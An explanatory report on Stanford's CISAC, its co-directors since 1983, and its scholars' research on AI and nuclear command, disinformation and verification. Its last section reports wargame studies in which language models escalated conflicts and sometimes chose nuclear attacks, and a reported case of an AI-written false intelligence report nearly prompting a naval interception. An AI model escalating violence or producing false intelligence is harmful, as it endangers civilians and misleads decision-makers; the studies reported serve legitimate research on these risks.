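# Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation: Its Leaders and Its Research on AI and National Security

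## What is CISAC, and who has led it since 1983?

The Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) is a research and teaching center at Stanford University. Its scholars study nuclear weapons, war, terrorism, biological threats and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The center is part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI), Stanford's umbrella institute for research on world affairs. Two co-directors lead CISAC, one a social scientist and the other a natural scientist or engineer. In the autumn of 2026, FSI announced new appointments to both posts. James Fearon, a political scientist, became the social science co-director on September 16, and Mykel Kochenderfer, an engineer who works on automated decision-making, becomes the science co-director on January 1, 2027.

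### From a course to a center

CISAC grew out of the teach-ins at Stanford during the Vietnam War. At one of them, John W. Lewis, a political scientist who specialized in China, met Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who ran the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and John Barton, a law professor. According to CISAC's own history, the three found that students knew little about war or how governments make security policy, and decided to teach them. Their course, "Arms Control and Disarmament", began in 1970, and a descendant of it still runs every winter.

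Barton described the unusually mixed teaching staff in remarks at the center's 25th anniversary celebration (CISAC, 2009). Lewis taught deterrence theory, the study of how a threat of retaliation can prevent an attack. Panofsky and a fellow physicist, Sidney Drell, explained nuclear weapons and the nuclear fuel cycle. Barton covered efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, two historians covered Europe and NATO, and Joshua Lederberg of the medical school covered chemical and biological warfare. In another course from those years, students played American and Russian negotiators and tried to limit missiles that carry several warheads, before the real negotiators had reached that issue.

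The course grew into a center with money from the Ford Foundation. A 1973 grant paid for the course and a textbook, and a 1974 grant paid for five years of training and research. In 1978 the foundation gave endowment funds to Stanford and three other university centers. Stanford finished matching its share in 1983 and, on May 16 of that year, established the Center for International Security and Arms Control, with Lewis and Drell as the first co-directors. CISAC's obituary of Lewis dates a precursor center of the same name to 1970. However, 1983 is the safer date because the anniversary speakers and the official history describe only a course and a program that early.

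The new center worked on relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and on the technical side of arms control. Readers need two terms from that field to follow what its scholars later wrote about AI. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and equipment that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on orders.

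The early work's effect on policy is hard to judge. Gloria Duffy, a fellow in the 1980s, told the anniversary audience that CISAC's studies of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, became the basis for the program's eventual cancellation. She recalled Drell's reply, "the moon doesn't shoot back," to those who thought hitting a missile was no harder than hitting the moon. But Duffy was a friend of the center speaking at its celebration, and she offered no evidence that the studies, rather than cost or the end of the Cold War, led to the cancellation.

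The record is firmer for Track II dialogue, talks between experts from two countries who don't represent their governments. CISAC counts China, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia among its partners in such talks. Lewis first visited North Korea in 1986 and kept going back. In January 2004 he took along Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Thomas Fingar, a Stanford colleague, said the Stanford visits to the Yongbyon nuclear site provided virtually the only direct information on what was happening there. In 2010 the North Koreans showed Hecker a modern uranium enrichment plant, which he then revealed publicly.

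Stanford's CISAC is easy to confuse with the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which has the same initials. That committee is part of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, and it holds its own dialogues with China, Russia and India. Some people have belonged to both bodies. John Lewis served on the committee, and Jeffrey Lewis, a senior research scholar at the Stanford center, serves on it now, according to CISAC's *Jeffrey Lewis*.

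After the Cold War, the center added civil wars, peacekeeping and the safeguarding of nuclear material to its agenda. In 1998 it moved to larger quarters and replaced "Arms Control" in its name with "Cooperation", keeping the acronym CISAC. It added terrorism to its agenda after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### The two seats

FSI says CISAC has two leaders because it believes hard security problems need scholars from different disciplines, a reason repeated in CISAC's *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026). Rodney Ewing, a mineralogist who became science co-director in 2017, had a better argument, drawn from his work on nuclear waste. He told CISAC that he had begun with technical questions and learned over several decades that technical solutions were not enough. He had since turned to asking why universities, laboratories and federal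 agencies fail to arrive at them. No study compares CISAC with centers that have a single head, so the case for having two rests on experiences like his.

The table lists everyone who has held either seat. Each column is in chronological order, so two people in the same row did not necessarily serve together.

| Social science | Natural science or engineering |
|---|---|
| John Lewis, 1983–1991 | Sidney Drell, 1983–1989 |
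| David Holloway, 1991–1997 | William Perry, 1988–1993 |
| Scott Sagan, 1998–2011 | Michael May, 1993–2000 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, 2011–2013 | Christopher Chyba, about 2000–2005 |
| Amy Zegart, 2013–2018 | Siegfried Hecker, 2007–2013 |
| Colin Kahl, 2018–2021 | David Relman, 2013–2017 |
| Scott Sagan, 2021–2026 | Rodney Ewing, 2017–2024 |
| James Fearon, since September 16, 2026 | Mykel Kochenderfer, from January 1, 2027 |

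Some of these dates conflict with Stanford's own statements. FSI has twice dated the end of Sagan's first term to 2012, in the Fearon announcement and earlier in CISAC's *Scott Sagan to Co-Lead Center for International Security and Cooperation*. But CISAC (2011) reported that Cuéllar, a law professor, had succeeded Sagan on September 1, 2011, and Sagan (2026), in *Curriculum Vitae*, also ends the term in 2011. The 2011 date is better supported because it comes from a notice published that month and from Sagan's own record, while the 2012 date comes from two later press releases, the second of which may have copied the first.

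The sources also leave unclear when Drell handed over to Perry, later US secretary of defense. Hoover Institution's *Sidney D. Drell* gives 1989 as the end of Drell's term, while CISAC's *William J. Perry* gives 1988 as the start of Perry's. Either their terms overlapped or one date is a year off. Chyba's dates, probably 2000 to 2005, are inferred. CISAC reported in an undated notice that he was leaving for Princeton after five years as co-director, and SETI Institute's *Christopher Chyba* shows that the chair he held at the institute while at Stanford ended in 2005. According to CISAC, May's seven-year term ended in January 2000, which fits Chyba starting that year. Hecker took office in January 2007 and handed over to Relman by February 2013. CISAC called this a five-year tenure, although the dates are closer to six years apart.

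Three people have served temporarily as co-director. Stephen Stedman, a political scientist, was acting co-director in the 2002–03 academic year, according to CISAC. Lynn Eden, the center's longtime associate director for research, was acting co-director in 2008–09 while Sagan was on sabbatical, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Eden to share leadership of CISAC*. Harold Trinkunas was interim co-director in 2021, after Kahl left to become under secretary of defense for policy and before Sagan returned.

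Sagan directed CISAC alone for a time after Chyba left, although the center often says it has always had two co-directors. The science co-director position has been harder to fill, and the center searched worldwide for a scientist until it appointed Hecker.

The choice of scientist fairly reflects the center's concerns at the time. Drell was a theoretical physicist. May had run Livermore and Hecker had run Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Relman is a microbiologist, and when he arrived in 2013, Gerhard Casper, then director of FSI, called the appointment of a life scientist "an innovative step", according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *CISAC welcomes microbiologist David Relman as co-director*. The seat then returned to a specialist in nuclear materials, Ewing, and now goes to Kochenderfer, a specialist in algorithms.

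### The handover of 2024 to 2027

Ewing died on July 13, 2024, at the age of 77, according to Stanford Report's *Rod Ewing, geoscientist and nuclear security expert, has died* (2024). Trinkunas, by then deputy director, and Kelly Remus, the associate director, signed the letter in which CISAC (2024) told its community. Neither the letter nor the announcement of Fearon's appointment two years later named a successor or an acting science co-director, though the announcement promised news of the other co-director in November 2026. On December 3, 2026, CISAC's home page still listed Fearon alone under "Leadership". The center therefore seems to have had no science co-director for almost two and a half years, while first Sagan and then Fearon led it. AI advanced very quickly during that time, and CISAC, which explains itself by the pairing of two disciplines, had only one of them represented in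 its top leadership.

Fearon, who succeeded Sagan in the social science seat, has been at Stanford since 1998. He is known for his work on the causes of war, on how states bargain and signal in a crisis, and on deterrence. In 2021 and 2022 he advised the US Department of Defense, mainly on the 2022 National Defense Strategy. His book *Worse than War*, written with Anke Hoeffler and published in 2026, compares the costs of war with those of violence between individuals. He, too, has a research interest in AI. His current subjects include AI and the stability of nuclear deterrence, and the risk that American and Chinese military postures lead to escalation in the western Pacific.

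Kochenderfer, whose background is in aviation, is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics, directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, and is a senior fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). His earlier research led to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends maneuvers to the pilot to prevent a midair collision. The pilot has seconds to decide whether to trust software that itself has only seconds to find the right maneuver. This is a small, well-defined version of the problem that military users of AI now face.

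In an interview published with the announcement, CISAC's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026), he said AI can now do things that he would not have imagined possible five years earlier. He worries about "premature reliance on these technologies before they have been adequately validated". Validating a system means gathering enough evidence, before people depend on it, that it will behave safely in the conditions it will meet. This is difficult even for collision avoidance, because dangerous encounters are rare and nobody can stage them with passengers aboard. It is harder for a general-purpose AI model because nobody can list its tasks in advance.

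Kochenderfer also wants to know how countries can coordinate when AI-related security incidents occur. He looks to aviation and nuclear technology, where shared standards and the exchange of safety information have played important roles, and says he wants to find out how those lessons might apply to AI and what needs to be done differently. The comparison with aviation is weak in one respect. Airlines and their governments all want fewer crashes and lose little by reporting a fault, but a government whose military AI has failed may have strong reasons to hide the failure, especially from rivals. Kochenderfer has not yet started the job, so these are still plans for research.

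As an undergraduate, he studied under Sagan in "International Security in a Changing World", the successor to the 1970 course.

### Programs that deal with AI

Of the programs that the Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI) named in September 2026, the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance comes closest to focusing on AI, though none has AI as its only subject. According to FSI, it studies the global effects of digital innovation, including cybersecurity and AI, and how the United States and its allies can keep their competitive edge in the AI race. Kahl was its faculty director before he became head of FSI, and CISAC's staff list names Andrew Grotto as the program's director. The program partly studies how to win a competition, while the incoming science co-director says he is particularly interested in how to build international consensus. The two aims can coexist, but they lead to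 different choices on practical matters such as how much to tell China about an AI failure.

Cybersecurity has a longer history at the center. Eden recalled at the anniversary that CISAC had done some work on it in the 1990s. When Zegart was appointed in 2013, she said she meant to expand the center's work on emerging issues, including cybersecurity and drones. She also founded and co-directed the Stanford Cyber Policy Program, according to the Clements Center's *Amy Zegart*. FSI now refers to an "evolving agenda" on cyber policy and security.

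The program on Biosecurity and Global Health looks for ways to anticipate and prevent misuse of the life sciences and to deal with new infectious diseases. Kochenderfer names biosecurity and cybersecurity as areas where AI's rapid advance raises safety problems that engineers cannot solve without help from people who understand political systems, though FSI does not describe the program as an AI program. The center also has an initiative on Existential Risks, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. FSI lists it among the center's continuing activities but does not say what it does about AI.

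Much of the center's thinking on AI therefore comes from individuals, several of whom have other employers or titles. CNAS's *Dr. Colin H. Kahl*, a biography from before he took over FSI, lists Kahl as a scholar at both CISAC and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Zegart has long held a fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research institute at Stanford that is separate from FSI. A paper that either of them publishes through Brookings or Hoover is less closely tied to CISAC than one the center itself produces.

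Former leaders also have ties to the AI industry. Cuéllar later became a justice of the California Supreme Court and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. As of January 2026, he was due to return to Stanford to head a research center for the behavioral sciences, according to Social Science Space's *Tino Cuéllar Named Director of the Center for Advanced Study* (2026). Social Science Space's *Tiedens Takes Permanent Post Directing CASBS* (2026) reports that he took office in July and left almost immediately for a newly created job at the AI company Anthropic.

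| Scholar | Tie to CISAC in December 2026 | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| James Fearon | Social science co-director | Senior fellow, FSI; professor of political science |
| Mykel Kochenderfer | Science co-director from January 1, 2027 | Associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics; senior fellow, HAI |
| Scott Sagan | Senior fellow; co-director until September 2026 | Professor of political science |
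| Colin Kahl | Senior fellow; former co-director | Director of FSI since January 1, 2026; earlier also a scholar at Brookings |
| Amy Zegart | Former co-director | Senior fellow, FSI; senior fellow, Hoover Institution (undated biography) |
| Andrew Grotto | Research scholar; director, Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance | None listed |
| Jeffrey Lewis | Senior research scholar | Distinguished fellow, Foreign Policy Research Institute; member of the National Academies committee |

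## What do CISAC scholars say about AI and nuclear weapons?

Among CISAC scholars, Herbert Lin has given the fullest account of AI and nuclear weapons. He is a senior research scholar at Stanford who trained as a physicist and once worked on arms control for the House Armed Services Committee. He publishes mostly outside CISAC. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, a workshop paper by Slovic and Lin (2018), lists him under both the Hoover Institution and CISAC. In March 2025 he gave a talk at the center titled *AI and the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2025). Three months later he set out his views at length in the *Texas National Security Review*, which Stanford does not publish.

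In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch, and nobody minds if an officer at a nuclear command uses auto-complete. The hard cases lie between these extremes, in tasks such as maintaining missiles, planning their routes, combining sensor data and suggesting options to commanders. The public doesn't know how any country uses AI for these tasks. But the question is practical for the United States, which is modernizing its command and control systems. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) points out that American early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches.

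### Three ways AI could raise the risk

Lin describes three scenarios, and only one of them puts AI inside nuclear command and control.

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are very hard to find, so a country that has them can expect to retaliate even after a surprise attack. If an adversary could locate them by combining AI with better sensors, it might be more tempted to strike first. A government cannot remove this danger by being careful with its own AI, because the danger comes from another country's. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment discussed this possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have good reason to hesitate, since one missed submarine could destroy several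 cities. Even if deterrence holds, the two guests think AI could cause arms races and force dangerously short response times, according to a summary by Rodriguez.

In another scenario, AI combines all early-warning data and judges whether an attack is under way. Lin believes such a system would almost certainly have mistaken a false alarm in November 1979 for a real attack.

In the remaining scenario, an AI has authority to attack satellites during a conventional war. Some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so the side that loses them may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. In slides for a talk that November, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) illustrates this risk with the US Navy's Aegis combat system. In 2008 a ship with Aegis shot at a satellite with a missile built for defense, after a software change and the addition of some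 instruments. Aegis is highly automated, and its maker is now adding AI. If a Chinese early-warning satellite detected a launch from such a ship, China could interpret it as an attack on satellites, and Washington has not promised to keep a human in the loop for such attacks.

### Five principles and six criteria

From these cases Lin draws five principles:

1. Humans remain the most important element in nuclear command and control.
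2. Nobody can judge the risk of AI apart from a country's forces, doctrine and command arrangements.
3. Nations are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI in nuclear forces, because they could not verify them.
4. Each nation can still reduce the risks from its own use of AI.
5. In the right place, AI can strengthen human control over nuclear weapons.

The second principle has uncomfortable consequences for countries with missiles in silos. Those missiles are vulnerable, so a country may plan to launch them on warning, before the attacker's warheads land. A mistaken AI warning is most dangerous to a country with such plans. Scrapping the silo missiles would reduce that danger without changing the software, though Lin doesn't say whether the United States should do so.

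His example for the fifth principle is the Pentagon's program for checking that people who work with nuclear weapons remain reliable. AI could flag signs of trouble for a person to review, or recognize staff by how they walk.

The fourth principle comes with a checklist of six conditions that each make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to two tasks. Lin himself gives predictive maintenance (replacing parts shortly before they fail) as an example of a low-stakes use. The other verdicts in the table follow from his definitions.

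| Condition | Predicting when a part will fail | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes are low | Yes: an error wastes a part or idles a vehicle | No: a false alarm could start a nuclear war |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes: airlines do it | Only loosely: companies combine sensor data, but not to detect missile attacks |
| A person has time to review the output | Yes: usually days | No: minutes |
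| Someone can check the output against the facts | Yes: a technician can examine the part | Not until warheads arrive or fail to |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes: crews can go back to a fixed schedule | Only if staff still see the raw data and know how to read it |
| Someone can limit the worst consequences | Yes: there are spares | Before a launch, perhaps; nobody can recall a missile |

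The false alarm of 1979 is an example of what the right-hand column describes. On November 9, computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile strike because someone had loaded a training tape into the live system. Lin argues that a realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so recognizing it as a tape requires information that isn't in the data.

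Lin slightly understates how well a machine might have handled the 1979 false alarm. The false data was in the headquarters computer, while the satellites and radars showed no attack. Officers checked with the sensor sites and ended the alert within minutes. An AI connected separately to each sensor might have noticed the same mismatch. However, Lin doesn't mention that developers would have to use simulations to train an AI to recognize a large nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever suffered one. The 1979 tape was a simulation, and an AI trained on such material might easily mistake it for a real attack.

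In his slides, Lin scores five parts of nuclear command on the same checklist. Managing the forces day to day meets all six conditions, planning meets five, directing forces meets two, and the decision to use nuclear weapons meets only one. Monitoring the situation, including early warning, meets about four, which is surprisingly high given the 1979 example. This seems to be because monitoring also includes a lot of slow, routine work, such as tracking whether one's own forces are ready. Lin calls the scoring a strawman and says people must assess AI function by function, though his table suggests that the functions need to be divided into smaller ones.

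Counting how many conditions an application meets has another weakness. Lin says the six conditions can't be measured on a common scale, but also that the more of them an application meets, the better. A system could have commercial counterparts, checkable outputs and an off switch and still be capable of ending civilization. Low stakes and a way to limit the damage should probably be requirements whenever an error could lead to a launch.

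### Why safeguards fail

Scott Sagan, twice co-director of CISAC, gave a more general reason for caution long before today's AI. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tests two theories about whether organizations can run dangerous technology safely. Optimists hold that they can, with backups, training and a habit of learning from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and whose faults spread faster than people can stop them. American nuclear weapons seemed to be evidence against Perrow's theory, since no accident had ever set off a nuclear explosion or a war. Sagan found many more close calls in the military's records than the optimists' theory would predict.

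One of them closely resembles the 1979 false alarm. On October 28, 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon. A tape also caused the 1979 alarm.

Sagan also found that safeguards can create danger. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. It had been monitoring an early-warning radar so that commanders could tell whether the radar had broken down or been destroyed. If the plane had hit the radar or a bomb had exploded, it would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

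This is relevant to Lin's last condition, for which he calls in his slides for an independent monitor that can step in when an AI fails. Such a monitor adds another part that can fail, and people who know it is there may check less carefully themselves. It may well be worth having, but it does not prove that the system is safe.

### Why "human in the loop" promises too little

The United States, Britain and France have promised human control over nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi jointly stressed the need for it in November 2024. Lin welcomes such statements but thinks they leave out what the human is supposed to do. He imagines a fully automated system that uses satellite and radar data to give a leader a confident recommendation. The leader still makes the decision, which satisfies the promise, but knows only what the machine has supplied and has no independent way to question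 it.

Automation bias, people's tendency to defer too readily to a computer's recommendations, makes this worse. Lin's evidence for it is thin (a consulting firm's web page and a magazine column), but psychologists have observed the effect in flight simulators since the 1990s. He prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control". He admits that they are vague too, but they at least raise the question of what the person must be able to see, check and refuse.

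A recent incident shows how this can happen well below the level of a president. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described a report, circulated in the US military during the war with Iran that spring, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a large language model to write the report, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reported that officials found the error shortly before the operation. The story depends on unnamed sources. If it is right, people were involved from the start and still nearly acted on false information. People also caught the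 mistake, but they had more time than a missile warning would give them.

Lin has since become less confident in humans as well. In 2025 he wrote that people bring wisdom, compassion and mercy to nuclear decisions. In October 2026 he and the psychologist Paul Slovic published *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which is mostly about how those feelings fail. They draw on *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a set of survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and only slightly lower, at 27.6 percent, among those told it would kill 2 million.

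When participants then saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent. But support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. All the casualty figures were accurate within the story. Slovic and Lin conclude that better information from AI cannot by itself make leaders give suffering its proper weight, and they want institutions that restrain leaders from acting on their worst impulses. The experiments involved neither AI nor real decision-makers, so the link to AI is an inference. The inference is reasonable where software draws up the list of options, because changing the list was enough to change people's answers.

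### Disinformation from outside the system

AI can also affect nuclear decisions without any government installing it, Lin argues in a March 2026 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. Language models produce enormous volumes of text, and increasingly images and video. They take little skill to use, so many more groups can now spread convincing falsehoods.

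In passages reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin describes analysts overloaded with false leads that are plausible enough to need checking. Analysts don't have time to check them all in a crisis, and tired people in a hurry fall back on their biases. Meanwhile, fake material may have shaped the first assessments and briefings. A leader could then make a grave decision about an unlikely event that didn't happen.

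The article works through three scenarios that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) newsletter calls hypothetical yet plausible. In *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, his introduction to the issue in which the article appeared, Drollette (2026) explains that AI in these scenarios shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals that nuclear powers use to show one another their intentions. He answers readers who find the scenarios far-fetched by pointing to October 2022, when Russia falsely alleged that Ukraine was planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. That episode shows that a nuclear power will use disinformation in a crisis. It is weaker evidence for Lin's mechanism, because the Russian government made the claim openly, Western governments quickly rejected it, and nobody had to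 find it among a flood of other lies.

Lin's concern predates the technology. He and Slovic wrote their 2018 paper for a CISAC workshop on how the global information ecosystem affects the risk of nuclear conflict.

### Could anyone verify a limit on AI?

Cold War arms control depended on visible evidence. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, and could monitor missile tests. AI work happens indoors, and most of it is civilian. Inspectors would learn little from looking at a computer unless they could see the code it was actually running, and Lin thinks a determined cheat could easily disguise what the code was for. Machine learning makes verification even harder because, as he explains elsewhere in the article, what such a system has learned is stored in a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot interpret. He concludes that agreements to limit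 military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable" and that nations should not rely on them.

Lin's conclusion has some historical support. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it. But his conclusion is strongest against a ban on AI that helps a country strike first, because countries would gain the most by cheating on such a ban. It is weaker against modest understandings, and he allows in his slides that rivals could share concerns and promise in principle to keep humans in charge.

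A more promising idea in the slides is to limit the weapons that make leaders hurry. Lin mentions bans on anti-satellite weapons, weapons that strike the ground from space, and submarine-launched missiles that fly low, fast paths. With more time to decide, governments would feel less pressure to hand work to AI. Other countries could also detect many violations, because tests of such weapons are hard to hide.

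### Does the argument survive the AI of 2026?

Two proofs found with AI in late 2026 cast doubt on a claim in Lin's 2025 article, that machine learning cannot create anything entirely new and only reorganizes or reinterprets what people already know. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

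If Lin replied that every theorem follows from axioms people already had, the same reasoning would make human mathematicians mere reorganizers too, and the claim would no longer describe a limit of AI.

None of his five principles depends on that claim. He argues for human control because of automation bias and because a leader can check little, and a more inventive AI would make both problems worse. His verification argument concerns what inspectors can see. Even his point about the training tape requires only the narrower claim that a system cannot detect that someone loaded a tape if nothing in its data indicates it, and that claim still holds.

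The proofs fit his checklist rather well. A computer checked every step of the Riemann proof, so nobody had to trust Claude's judgment, but no such checker exists for an adversary's intentions.

Lin's forecasts are more open to doubt. In his slides, he calls radically new kinds of nuclear weapon "probably unlikely", partly because scientists have explored the possible designs so thoroughly. But mathematicians had also explored the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly. Physics still limits what AI can do, and no program can find a submarine that leaves no detectable trace. Even so, Lin's scenario about finding submarines deserves more weight now than when he wrote it.

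### More AI, or stricter limits?

Lin is somewhere in the middle of this debate, as he thinks many nuclear uses of AI are harmless or helpful and a few are potentially catastrophic. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to a similar argument they had made two years earlier, that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

Others want firmer rules. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* that a July 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders warned that AI was rapidly eroding human control over nuclear decisions. The participants urged governments to halt both the AI and the nuclear arms race. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls on the main nuclear powers to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to keeping effective human control over any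 use of nuclear weapons. It also proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps toward nuclear escalation, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Lin's doubts about verification are a reason not to rely on a binding agreement, and Sagan's history suggests testing the firebreaks for dangers of their own. But the association and Lin hold similar views on retaliation plans, since both see that a rushed response makes a false warning deadly.

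In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz examine how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. In *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (2026), a podcast with Ankit Panda, they explained that automating the launch could make the threat more credible. If their logic is sound, a government might want an automated launch because it removes the chance to back down, and Lin was too quick to dismiss the idea as absurd.

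James Fearon, CISAC's new social science co-director, did some of the basic work on this kind of reasoning. In a 1997 article he distinguished two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can do something expensive up front, such as moving troops, or it can "tie its hands" so that backing down later would hurt it. An automated launch system would be an extreme case of tied hands. But a rival must believe the system exists and works as described, and Lin's verification problem applies here too, because outsiders cannot inspect the code. A government could bluff about its automation, or it could build the system and fail to convince anyone, in which case it would bear all the risk of a false alarm and gain no deterrence. Fearon's current research, according to CISAC, includes AI and the stability of nuclear deterrence.

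## What have they found about AI in war, intelligence and competition with China?

Herbert Lin argues for caution about AI in nuclear command mostly from history and reasoning. Two experiments from 2024 tested language models more directly by putting them in wargames, which are simulated conflicts where human or AI players choose actions and see the consequences.

Max Lamparth, an AI safety researcher, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming program, worked on both experiments, but only the later one is clearly CISAC research. None of the earlier paper's authors lists CISAC as an affiliation. On the later paper, Lamparth lists both CISAC and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, while Harold Trinkunas and Oriana Skylar Mastro, a specialist on the Chinese military, list only CISAC.

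### Language models as governments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. The countries were simplified versions of real ones, and some wanted to overturn the existing world order. Each day, every copy wrote down its private reasoning, then chose up to three actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. It could also send messages. At the end of each day, another model summarized the consequences. The team tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios: a quiet start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

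The researchers scored each action by how far it escalated a conflict: −2 for a conciliatory act, 0 for an ordinary one, 4 for a show of force, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack.

GPT-3.5 escalated most. Its average escalation score in the quiet scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the jumps. All the models built up their armed forces. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat in the quiet scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks about 7 percent of the time. It once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason.

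These results are less conclusive than they look. Average scores ended higher than they began for every model, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. The countries had conflicting goals from the start, which made conflict more likely. No humans played this game, so the results cannot show that models are more aggressive than people.

### Language models against experts

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues added a comparison with humans. They recruited 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds and put them in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confront an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The team first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the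 team's advice. It misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan what to do next. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefings, and each model simulated whole teams, including their discussions. The table gives two of the comparisons Lamparth and colleagues made.

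| Players | Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference from the experts in how often they were chosen | Chance of an aggressive second move after a conciliatory first one |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Not applicable | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

The margins of error in the last column overlap, so it is only weak evidence that the experts were more restrained. The other column is more surprising because the oldest and weakest model behaved most like the experts.

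All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the humans did, so they weren't simply more warlike. But they reacted strangely to instructions. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities than when it left them out.

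The models also failed to represent different kinds of people. When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an "aggressive sociopath", the choices did not change significantly. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when told to, and the researchers called their discussions a "farcical harmony". Military planners run wargames partly to learn how a cautious team and a reckless one would handle the same crisis, so failing to show that difference is a serious defect in a tool that might replace human players.

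### Do such games predict how governments will use AI?

Companies have since replaced all the models in both experiments, and later studies have had mixed results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple, non-technical interventions that substantially reduced escalation in a wargame design taken from an earlier study. It concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of simulated nuclear crises between three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever gave in. But every game was a crisis between nuclear powers, so that rate does not apply to ordinary diplomacy. The 2024 finding that holds up best is that small changes in the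 setup can greatly change what a model does.

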